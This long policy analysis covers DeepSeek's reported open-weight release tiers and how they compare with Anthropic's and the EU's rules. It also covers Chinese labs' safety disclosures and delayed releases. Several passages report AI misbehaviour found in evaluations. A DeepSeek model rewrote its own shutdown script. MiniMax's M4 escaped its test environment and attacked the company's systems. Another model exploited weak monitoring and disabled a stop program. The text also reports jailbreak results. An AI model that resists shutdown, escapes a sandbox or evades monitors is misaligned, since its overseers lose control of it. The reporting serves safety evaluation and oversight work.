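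观察者网 reports that DeepSeek also plans evaluations during training and after major updates. If safety scores fall unexpectedly, staff are to trace the cause and adjust the training data, the training method or their detection tools. This is the closest the reported text comes to regulating development, but it includes no point at which staff must stop training.

### How a model gets its tier

DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through an API. It repeats the comparison for each risk area and ignores general rankings. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that a model that trails the leaders on average could still be the most dangerous in one area.

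Let *m* be the new model's level in one risk area, *o* the level of the strongest open model and *f* that of the leading closed models. The tiers are then:

| Tier | Position | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | *m* < *o* | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | *o* ≤ *m* < *f* | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without service filters, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
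| L3 | *m* ≥ *f* | Red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

Press accounts differ a little on what *m* measures. 观察者网 describes it as performance on benchmarks, while 程 describes it as the level of risk. Benchmark scores are easier to compare, but two models with the same score can pose different risks if one refuses dangerous requests more reliably.

DeepSeek takes its red lines, which no model should cross, from version 2.0 of the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The four risk areas have five red lines between them, perhaps because chemical and biological weapons have one each. Each red line describes a danger by where the model runs, who might cause the harm and which ability makes it possible.

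### Why the weights need their own approval

A model approved for DeepSeek's website or API is not automatically approved for download. Once the weights are released, DeepSeek can no longer filter requests, suspend an account or withdraw the model. In November, in an evaluation commissioned by DeepSeek, Concordia AI found that one of the company's models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews.

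DeepSeek therefore plans to test every candidate for open release with the service-level filters off. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that this reflects how other people could run the model. Switching off the filters leaves in place the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the model, though, and a downloader can weaken those with further training, often at little cost. None of the press accounts mentions testing a model that evaluators have deliberately retrained this way.

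For an L2 model, DeepSeek must prioritise safeguards that still work after release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The policy also relies on licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the four kinds of harm. But DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which in its standard form places no restrictions on use. The company would need separate terms or a different licence to give this safeguard any legal force, and even then it would do little to deter criminals.

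The requirements for an L3 model are stricter. DeepSeek may publish its weights only if the analysis finds that the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards, is below the red line by a safety margin, and the company documents that margin internally. The margin has no fixed number, and DeepSeek relies on expert judgement to decide whether it is large enough.

An AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee oversees the policy and must approve every open release at L2 or L3. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. They come from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts. Chinese rules from 2023 require an ethics committee to have at least seven members, which may explain the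 number.

Product and operations staff usually want to release a model quickly, and at DeepSeek they sit on the body that can stop a release. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate safety must be organisationally independent of those that manage releases, a partial remedy that the other accounts don't mention. Both sets of teams still answer to the same management, and the founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the company.

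### One model from test to decision

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a model called M. Its evaluators score M and the two reference points from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a more dangerous ability. All the numbers are invented.

| Risk area | M | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 65 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 58 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
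| Harmful manipulation | 66 | 62 | 66 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 45 | 55 | L1 |

M averages 59, ten points below the closed model, but its manipulation score puts it in L3 for that area. A single L3 score triggers the strictest rule for its weights.

The evaluators first test M as a hosted service, with its filters on. They carry out the red-line analysis and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. DeepSeek then launches M on its website and API.

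Whether to release the weights is a separate decision. To make it, the evaluators switch off the filters and repeat the tests in all four areas. Suppose the red line for manipulation is a residual risk of 50, on another invented scale, and the team estimates M's risk at 44, give or take 8. The true figure could be as high as 52, which is over the line, so a careful committee would refuse to release the weights.

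DeepSeek can now pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech). Suppose the engineers retrain M and the estimate falls to 30, still with an error of 8. The worst case, 38, is now 12 points below the line. The team documents that margin and the committee approves the release. The team also needs to address the cyberattack score, because L2 has its own conditions, including that the committee consider a staged release.

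DeepSeek would then have to confirm in M's model card that it had evaluated M under the policy. The card would list the risk areas, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for publication.

The outcome depends heavily on how the committee treats uncertainty. A less careful committee could have published the weights because the first estimate, 44, was six points below the line. DeepSeek's evaluators must state their uncertainty, but no reported rule requires the margin below the line to be larger than the likely error.

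### How it compares with Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's RSP is the natural comparison, though Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models and so has never needed a rule for publishing them. The table uses version 3.0 of the RSP. "None reported" means the press accounts describe no such provision, but the full document may contain one.

| Provision | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
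| Thresholds | Tiers relative to other models, then red lines from the Shanghai framework | Fixed descriptions of dangerous abilities, such as substantial help with a biological weapon for someone with basic technical training |
| Required safeguards | Safety training, filters on the hosted service, and measures that survive release for L2 | Continued use of its current protections, with many stronger measures recommended for the whole industry and not promised by Anthropic alone |
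| Security of the weights | Protection against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, with no standard reported | Protection designed to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers |
| Internal use | None reported beyond evaluations during training | Risk Reports that also cover models in use inside the company |
| Outside review | Outside experts on the committee if needed, and a summary of external test results | Outside review of Risk Reports in some circumstances |
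| Reporting | A model card with every release, and a technical report where appropriate | System cards, a public safety roadmap, and Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Halting | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable | A delay in development if Anthropic believes it leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is significant |
| Who decides or can override | The ethics committee for L2 and L3 weights, with no override reported | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with board approval for changes to the policy |

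DeepSeek's policy is stricter in a few places. It covers mass manipulation, for which version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP has no threshold. Its rule against releases with unacceptable risk is also simpler than Anthropic's promise to delay, which depends on where Anthropic thinks it stands in the race. But DeepSeek decides for itself what is unacceptable, so its rule may be no harder to satisfy.

DeepSeek promises less than Anthropic on security and reporting. Its promise of "protection against theft" could mean anything from a password policy to a defence against foreign intelligence services. Anthropic names the kind of attacker it expects to stop, so outsiders can dispute that claim. Anthropic also has to report on a schedule, whereas DeepSeek doesn't have to publish anything until it releases a model.

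Internal use is probably the most important gap. 程 describes a policy for two channels, open weights and hosted services. But DeepSeek's own definition of loss of control includes models that create or improve other AI systems by themselves, which would most likely happen first on the developer's own computers. A company that kept a dangerous model off the market for months could comply fully with a release rule while still running that risk.

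刘 reports that Anthropic recently moved the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January to allow more time for safeguards, and that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. A rule about publishing weights would not have required either step. By that standard, DeepSeek has a release policy with some monitoring of training, but not a scaling policy, because it has no requirement to delay or pause training for safety.

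### What happens when the bar moves

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have already released, so a model can move to a lower tier without becoming any safer. Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 72 for cyberattacks, which puts it in L2. If a rival then publishes weights that score 75, the model moves down to L1. If DeepSeek has not yet published the model's weights, the extra conditions for cyberattacks no longer apply.

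A reasonable argument for this is that a criminal who can download the rival's model gains little from a weaker one, while honest users lose something if DeepSeek withholds it. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek also weighs the benefits for defenders, who can run open models on their own computers and build safety tools with them. Meta and the EU have used similar reasoning. Under its framework, Meta assesses whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already available for download.

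The argument is weaker than it looks, because two models with similar average scores can have different gaps in their knowledge. The second may help with the step at which the first fails, or be cheaper to run or easier to retrain. If every company takes the most dangerous open model as its standard, the least careful developer determines that standard for all of them. After one reckless release that crosses a red line, every slightly weaker model would count as L1, and red-line analysis is compulsory only from L2 upwards.

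DeepSeek's policy has two safeguards against this. Its evaluators must record how much a model adds to a cumulative risk, which should capture the effect of many small releases. The company has also promised not to release any model, including an L1 model, whose remaining risk is unacceptable. How well either safeguard works depends on how thorough the ordinary evaluation of an L1 model is, which reporters have described only in general terms.

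The upper threshold also moves, and American companies directly influence it. M is in L3 because its manipulation score of 66 equals that of the leading closed model. If an American company launched a hosted model that scored 78, M would drop to L2 and would no longer need a documented safety margin. Even if the American model had excellent filters and never harmed anyone, its launch would make it easier for DeepSeek to publish M's weights, which have no such filters.

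The same mechanism can also favour caution. DeepSeek compares its models with closed ones available through an API. If American companies keep their strongest models internal, the upper threshold stays where it is and DeepSeek's next model reaches L3 sooner. DeepSeek's rule would then become stricter without any pressure from customers, recruits or the press. This is not a race to the top, because the threshold depends on how capable the released models are, not how safe they are.

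The upper threshold will be difficult to measure. A hosted model may refuse questions about biological weapons that it could answer, which would make its score too low. DeepSeek would then set the threshold too low and put its own model in L3 too early, an error on the side of caution. Anthropic also restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, so DeepSeek may have to rely on Anthropic's published results or on others' tests to score Claude.

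### Where the wording came from

Much of the policy's wording closely follows the EU's code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. The code helps developers comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter specifies four systemic risks, and DeepSeek's four areas match them, except that DeepSeek leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons.

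Most lists of AI dangers overlap, so four matching areas alone would prove little. The details are much stronger evidence. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), a report for the Beijing News, gives DeepSeek's definition of loss of control. 观察者网 covers weapons and manipulation, and 程 covers the security of the weights.

| Subject | EU code of practice | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | The same three verbs, in the same order |
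| Behaviours behind it | After misalignment: self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to new goals, power-seeking, and building or improving AI autonomously | The same seven, in the same order |
| Stages of a weapon | Design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, use | The same six, in the same order |
| Targets of manipulation | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | The same two |
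| Threats to the weights | Unauthorised release, unauthorised access, theft | The same three, in the same order |

DeepSeek's policy lists the same seven behaviours as the European code, in the same order, including "self-reasoning", an unusual name for a danger. Someone almost certainly translated the European text or worked from a document that contained a translation. The code also calls for developers to study a model's abilities, its tendencies and the resources available to it. DeepSeek's policy attributes systemic risk to those three factors and to the setting in which the model runs. Both documents require a safety margin.

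Other similarities are weaker evidence. "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term, and the Act links it to a model's "high-impact capabilities". *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026), an article on the technology site IT之家 (IThome), reports that DeepSeek's policy focuses on "high-impact dual-use capabilities". "High-impact" resembles the Act's wording, but "dual-use", meaning suitable for both civilian and harmful purposes, is common in policy documents everywhere.

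DeepSeek cites a Chinese source for its red lines. In July 2025, the Shanghai framework already described dangers the way DeepSeek does, by deployment environment, threat source and enabling ability. DeepSeek may also have taken some of its European wording from that framework's second version, and DeepSeek's omission of nuclear weapons fits the Chinese framework better than the European code.

The reported text doesn't match any American company's policy as closely as it matches the European code. DeepSeek's tiers rank a model against its competitors and have no counterpart to Anthropic's safety levels. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a core category of its framework in 2025. Google DeepMind's list is closer, since it added harmful manipulation in September 2025, but the European code had included it two months earlier and shares phrases with DeepSeek's text. The general idea of thresholds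 with safeguards attached may still have come from American companies and reached DeepSeek through the EU's rules, which built on those companies' frameworks.

DeepSeek may have had a legal reason to follow the European text. The AI Act covers any general-purpose model that DeepSeek puts on the EU market. It relaxes some duties for open models, but not for those with systemic risk, and a model is presumed to be in that category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code also asks companies to publish a summary of their framework if this helps to manage the risks, and DeepSeek called its document a summary.

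That is only circumstantial evidence of a legal motive. No outlet reports that DeepSeek gave European law as its reason, and no Chinese company was on the Commission's list of signatories published in August 2025. DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework. It may have used the European code because it was a detailed, public text that several American companies had already accepted. ChinaTechNews warns that organisations subject to the AI Act may still need to test downloaded DeepSeek models themselves before using them for high-risk purposes.

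### What outsiders can check

The policy is real progress because outsiders can now see which dangers DeepSeek means to test for and who must approve a release. Previously, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, had relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, with no details of its scope or timing.

The removal makes even that less secure. DeepSeek may have taken the file down to correct it, or someone may have objected to it. The file summarises an internal policy, so its removal does not show that the company has abandoned the rules. But a company that takes down a public commitment without explanation can later dispute what it promised, and outsiders would have only news reports and saved copies as evidence.

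DeepSeek's next major model will provide the earliest check. Its model card should contain the confirmation statement, and anyone can check whether it does and whether the reasons for release are specific. If DeepSeek publishes the weights, independent researchers can also run the model without filters, compare it with the strongest open model at the time and judge whether it belonged in L1. But they could do this only after release, when no one can recall the weights.

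The safety margin is much harder to check. DeepSeek must document it internally but has not promised to publish the full analysis. Outsiders also cannot see how committee members vote, whether the evaluators are as independent as ChinaTechNews reports, or which models the company withholds. 刘 doubts that companies will enforce rules they wrote for themselves once safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek will face that conflict with its first L3 model, because it became known for open weights and many developers expect it to keep publishing them.

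## Do Chinese companies publish safety test results with their models?

Chinese companies usually do not publish safety test results with their models. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, found that only about one in a hundred releases by leading Chinese developers came with published safety results. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy promises a model card with every release, including a summary of its safety tests. Some of the leading developers test more than they publish, but publication matters for the race to the top because rivals and customers cannot respond to tests they don't know about.

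### What comes with a new model

In a 2026 system card, an American developer explains why it thinks a model is safe enough to release. In its February card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports the usual coding and reasoning scores. It also reports how often the model answers harmful requests, how well it resists instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file, and whether it shows signs of deception or sabotage. Anthropic also tests for dangerous capabilities in biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI research, and explains which AI Safety Level it chose as a result.

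A typical Chinese release document covers the model's abilities and little else. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation. The model's card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, describes the engineering in detail, including the model's trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time, and its 384 specialised sub-networks, called experts. It also compares the model's scores with those of its American rivals GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. K2.5 can split a job into parallel tasks and create specialised agents to carry them out, but benchmark scores for ability do not show how those agents would respond to a malicious instruction or how far they would get with a cyberattack.

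That leaves others to publish safety test results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by British and American government institutes on Moonshot's next major model, which the company launched in July 2026.

Z.ai publishes more than most Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute judged it more transparent than its Chinese peers, and when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it released the model's scores on tests of hacking ability. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can work out how to exploit real software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Z.ai tested. The company also opened a website where it claims that GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws,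 over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity.

A high score on a hacking test is a selling point, but it is also a sign that the model could be misused. American developers use such scores to decide whether a model's safeguards are strong enough. Z.ai's ranking shows that GLM-5.3 is good at security work, but not whether it would refuse to do the same work for a criminal. CAISI, the American institute that took part in the Kimi tests, noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on agent security for GLM-5.2, an earlier model. Agent security includes resistance to hidden instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents.

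### How rare published results are

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) lists the nine as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

The researchers looked for specific results they could match to a particular model version. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously did not count. The Russian security news site SecurityLab (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, reports that a result could concern harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

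| Finding | Releases | Share of all 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The rows do not quite add up. Six of the 31 results are in neither timing group, presumably because the researchers could not date them. Thirteen releases had no matched result but some disclosure, so their developers probably published something about safety too general to count.

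For safety test results that came out after a model's launch, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. With a six-week delay, thousands of people may have downloaded an open-weight model before its results come out.

The nine results available at launch were also narrow. Only four documents covered the model's behaviour, such as whether it gives harmful answers, and only three covered its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological threats. SecurityLab reports that GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of those abilities. It also describes reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, as the most noticeable gap, because 93% of them had no published results. That is slightly better than the figure for all releases, but it is more worrying, mainly because reasoning models are among the most capable.

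### What the percentage can hide

The count gives a small variant the same weight as a flagship model. Alibaba, for example, releases many Qwen models in several sizes, along with versions for coding or images. A company that published thorough tests of its largest model and then released nine smaller versions without separate reports would score 10%.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the average model family includes *n* releases, and that each of the 31 published results belongs to a different family. The share of families with at least one result is then

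31 × *n* / 857

Counting by family, with five releases in each, raises the share with a published result from 3.6% to about 18%. For half of all families to have a published result, the average family would need about 14 releases, or about 48 if only results available at launch count. These estimates favour the companies because they assume that each of the 31 results belongs to a different family, when some may well share one. Variants can therefore explain part of the low figure but probably not most of it.

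The figure also averages almost six years, and developers everywhere published less about safety in 2021 than they do now, so it may understate current practice. Two recent releases, GLM-5.3 and MiniMax's M4, suggest some improvement, although the count ended before M4 came out. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax disclosed several alarming findings from its tests and training. M4 broke published cryptographic schemes that nobody was known to have broken before. It also combined software flaws to escape from its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, which prompted the company to strengthen them.

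Both disclosures came from companies whose main business is their models. They may have more to gain from a good reputation among foreign developers than companies like Tencent or Baidu, whose AI supports a much larger business. This is a guess based on only two recent examples, and Moonshot, also a start-up, released K2.5 without any safety results.

SemiAnalysis's 3.6% figure covers only Chinese developers, and an American count by the same method would make it easier to judge. American companies also release minor variants, and sometimes important models, with little documentation. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model. The American share would certainly be below 100%, but leading American developers now normally publish a system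 card with a flagship model, which most of the Chinese companies do not.

Anthropic has cited an earlier finding that three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation. That is 23%, more than six times SemiAnalysis's share, but the earlier figure counts labs, so one report on one model is enough for a lab to be included, however many other models it releases without one. The earlier count also found no published evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. SemiAnalysis's three launch documents on cyber or biological capability may be a small advance on that, unless all three concern only hacking.

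### What DeepSeek reported about R1

DeepSeek's R1 is an example of a Chinese company disclosing a lot about a model's safety, but late. The paper released with the model in January 2025 covered training methods and benchmark scores and had no safety report. Outside researchers published safety results before DeepSeek did. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), published that April, found that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts and seemed much less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier model without the same reasoning training. The researchers also had R1 write jailbreaks, which worked on R1 itself and on small models from Google and Meta.

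In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised version of DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model. R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek added details about its training data and safety in response to the reviewers. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI platform Hugging Face, said that it is very hard to judge a system's risks if developers do not share much of this process publicly.

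The extended version of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains a long safety report. It first describes the filter on DeepSeek's own service. Software checks each user's question against a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3 with a list of 11 safety standards, and V3's verdict determines whether the service withdraws the answer. The standards cover weapons, hacking and self-harm. They also require compliance with local policies and forbid advice on getting around internet restrictions.

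DeepSeek then ran four groups of tests:

- **Public benchmarks:** six existing sets of questions on subjects such as bias, scams and dangerous instructions.
- **Its own questions:** 20 questions in each of 28 categories, in both Chinese and English, for a total of 1,120.
- **Other languages:** 9,330 questions in 50 languages, translated from that set.
- **Jailbreaks:** the same kinds of questions combined with 2,232 templates designed to trick a model into answering.

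OpenAI's GPT-4o model graded the answers to DeepSeek's own questions as safe, unsafe or refused. DeepSeek compared a sample of these grades with human judgements and found more than 95% agreement.

| Model | Unsafe answers, direct questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
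| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

On DeepSeek's hosted service, which has a safety filter, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than any of the American models tested, though mainly because it refused almost everything. Without the filter, it gave unsafe answers to about six in seven jailbreaks. Downloaded copies of R1 don't include the filter, and DeepSeek recommends that developers build a similar one.

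Guo and colleagues describe the safety of R1 without filters as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. Their results for direct questions and for other languages support that description, but their jailbreak results do not, since R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. The comparison is somewhat unfair to R1 because the American figures include any filters those companies apply to their own services, but it is still the right one for judging the danger of publishing the weights.

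Guo and colleagues are also too generous when they write that R1 performs exceptionally well on illegal activities. That is true only with the filter, which cuts unsafe answers in that category from 28.9% to 6.6%. Without it, R1 had the worst score of any model in the comparison. On HarmBench, a public benchmark, R1's safety score fell from 89.3% to 35.0% without the filter. Guo and colleagues attribute much of its weakness there to copyright, since R1 would write out song lyrics on request, which is a legal problem for DeepSeek but hardly a catastrophic one.

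In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a commentary on a Springer Nature website, a critic calls the safety evaluation very thorough but objects that all of it is static, while real attackers keep looking for new methods. The jailbreak templates partly answer this objection, but they are still a fixed list, and an attacker who fails with one can write another.

DeepSeek measured whether R1 would answer dangerous questions, but not the more important question of how useful its answers would be to someone trying to build a weapon or break into a network. A model that gives a recipe for a toxin would fail DeepSeek's test whether or not the recipe works, and only a dangerous-capability evaluation can show whether it does. DeepSeek knew that this mattered, because it warned in the paper that better reasoning could make dangerous plans more practical and that further training could remove R1's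 protections.

DeepSeek's safety report draws heavily on American work. One of its six public benchmarks consists of attacks that Anthropic collected while testing its own models, several of the scores come from a Stanford leaderboard, and DeepSeek used an OpenAI model for grading. All of these were available to DeepSeek because their makers had published them or sold access. This is good evidence that American testing methods spread. DeepSeek's more immediate reason for publishing the results, however, was that the journal's reviewers had asked about safety.

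### Do missing documents mean missing tests?

The simplest explanation for SemiAnalysis's count is that companies publish no results because they have none. Safety tests cost money, and a company rushing to release a model has an obvious reason to skip them. R1 gives this explanation some support. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, but its safety comparison includes a Claude model that came out in February and public scores that DeepSeek recorded in April, so the company assembled at least part of its safety report after the release.

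But DeepSeek also wrote that it built its set of 1,120 questions to monitor the safety of its models, which suggests regular internal testing. MiniMax's account of M4 suggests the same, since a company that reports an attack on its own systems must have been watching for one. SemiAnalysis acknowledges that companies could have tested privately.

The alternative view is that Chinese companies have less need to report to the public because they report to the state. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* explains that before releasing a chatbot to the Chinese public, a developer must satisfy the internet regulator about what it will say on politically sensitive subjects. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Chinese companies with following domestic rules, including compulsory content labels and incident reports. They thought these rules made Chinese companies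 more accountable than Western ones on some indicators.

This explains the missing test results on content much better than those on weapons. According to SecurityLab, Chinese regulation deals mainly with applications, content and the behaviour of AI agents, and does not require developers of the most advanced models to test for dangerous capabilities. A new version of a national safety framework, published in September 2026, mentions models that improve themselves or deceive their evaluators, but sets no binding thresholds for the most powerful systems. Officials are also building a safety benchmark for AI models, and the concerns behind it include data leaks and invented facts (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

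If a Chinese company publishes no test results on offensive content, that is weak evidence that it did no tests, because regulators probably required some. Missing results on biological weapons are stronger evidence, but not proof, since DeepSeek reportedly completed an evaluation of frontier risks without publishing it.

Outside organizations also test Chinese models, but only some of their results are public. CAICT, the government think tank that drafted the domestic safety pledge, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that CAICT's tests have identified high risks in Chinese models but that most of the reported results are anonymous. In October 2026, by contrast, a Chinese AI-safety group published test results for DeepSeek's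 latest model by name. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the group found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, but deceptive instructions could still mislead the model during a long task. The model could also exploit weak monitoring or switch off a program meant to stop it.

Anonymous safety test results can help a regulator, and a company can use its own results to fix a model, but anonymous results put almost no competitive pressure on companies.

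## Do Chinese companies hold back models they judge dangerous?

Some Chinese companies have begun to hold back models they judge dangerous, but mostly by limiting what the models can do or delaying release for a few weeks. Between August and December 2026, Z.ai delayed the release of one model's weights, Moonshot curbed its Kimi models' help with cyberattacks, and MiniMax launched a model with weakened hacking skills. None of the three has cancelled the open release of a flagship model for safety reasons.

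### The American precedent

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not offer it to the public. Instead, it gave major technology, cybersecurity and financial organisations early access through Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software also joined. Anthropic wanted them to secure that software before comparable tools became widely available.

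In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute agreed that the model was a step up over earlier frontier models, especially in simulated attacks that take many steps. Sceptics still accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests. OpenAI had released that model to the public, with safeguards.

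By the summer Anthropic was offering its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is publicly available, while Mythos 5 is a version without its cybersecurity safeguards, offered only to vetted organisations, according to Baptista and Chen's August report for Reuters on Z.ai's launch. OpenAI also makes organisations register before they can use its strongest hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by the American education company DeepLearning.AI. Neither company publishes these models' weights, so both can keep the limits indefinitely.

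### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would wait about two weeks before publishing the weights because of the model's hacking ability. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from further training. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

Z.ai's own tests show where the gains were largest:

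| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find a flaw in source code and confirm it (1,507 tasks) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into an attack (41 tasks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym | Build working attacks within six hours (869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's restricted model at finding flaws, but much worse at turning them into attacks. Even so, it more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench and more than tripled it on ExploitGym. Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. According to DeepLearning.AI, the company wanted a model that could find flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew more than intended.

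Z.ai first gave access to a group of launch partners and promised to widen it in steps. Vetted security partners took part in the safety evaluation. Z.ai also told reporters that it had added software that screens risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions, through a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

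Z.ai did release the weights, and Hugging Face has recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month. The model card contains pages of ability scores and notes on how Z.ai measured them, but it includes no results from the two-week evaluation and no names of the partners. Readers therefore can't tell from the card whether the evaluation changed the published weights or only the service that Z.ai runs itself.

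The delay was also shorter than it sounds, because Chinese developers often sell access to a model before they publish its weights. Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June, according to Dataconomy, and published the weights three days later. Moonshot planned a gap of 11 days for Kimi K3 in July. GLM-5.3's weights came about 11 days late by the GLM-5.2 schedule, but only about three days late by Moonshot's.

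The public could still use the model during those two weeks. DeepLearning.AI's article lists the weights as still to come, but it gives subscription prices from $18 a month and a price list for developers. It also reports that Z.ai had just published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters compared with the main model's 753 billion. If Flash shares much of the larger model's hacking ability, the delay protected the public less than the announcement suggested.

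### Moonshot's late limits

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and claimed that the model was competitive with Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). It released the weights on schedule later that month, under a licence that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, calls restrictive.

The restrictions in that licence protect Moonshot's revenue and do nothing to keep the model from criminals. According to TechInformed, a business that sells access to the model may need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above a certain size must carry Kimi branding. A company that uses K3 only internally is exempt from both.

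Moonshot kept to its schedule for releasing K3's weights despite some public warning. On 23 July, four days before Moonshot's self-imposed deadline, the British and American institutes UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of K3. They found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits (attacks that take advantage of a software flaw) or carry out offensive operations. The institutes updated the assessment in August, so Moonshot may not have seen every finding before the release.

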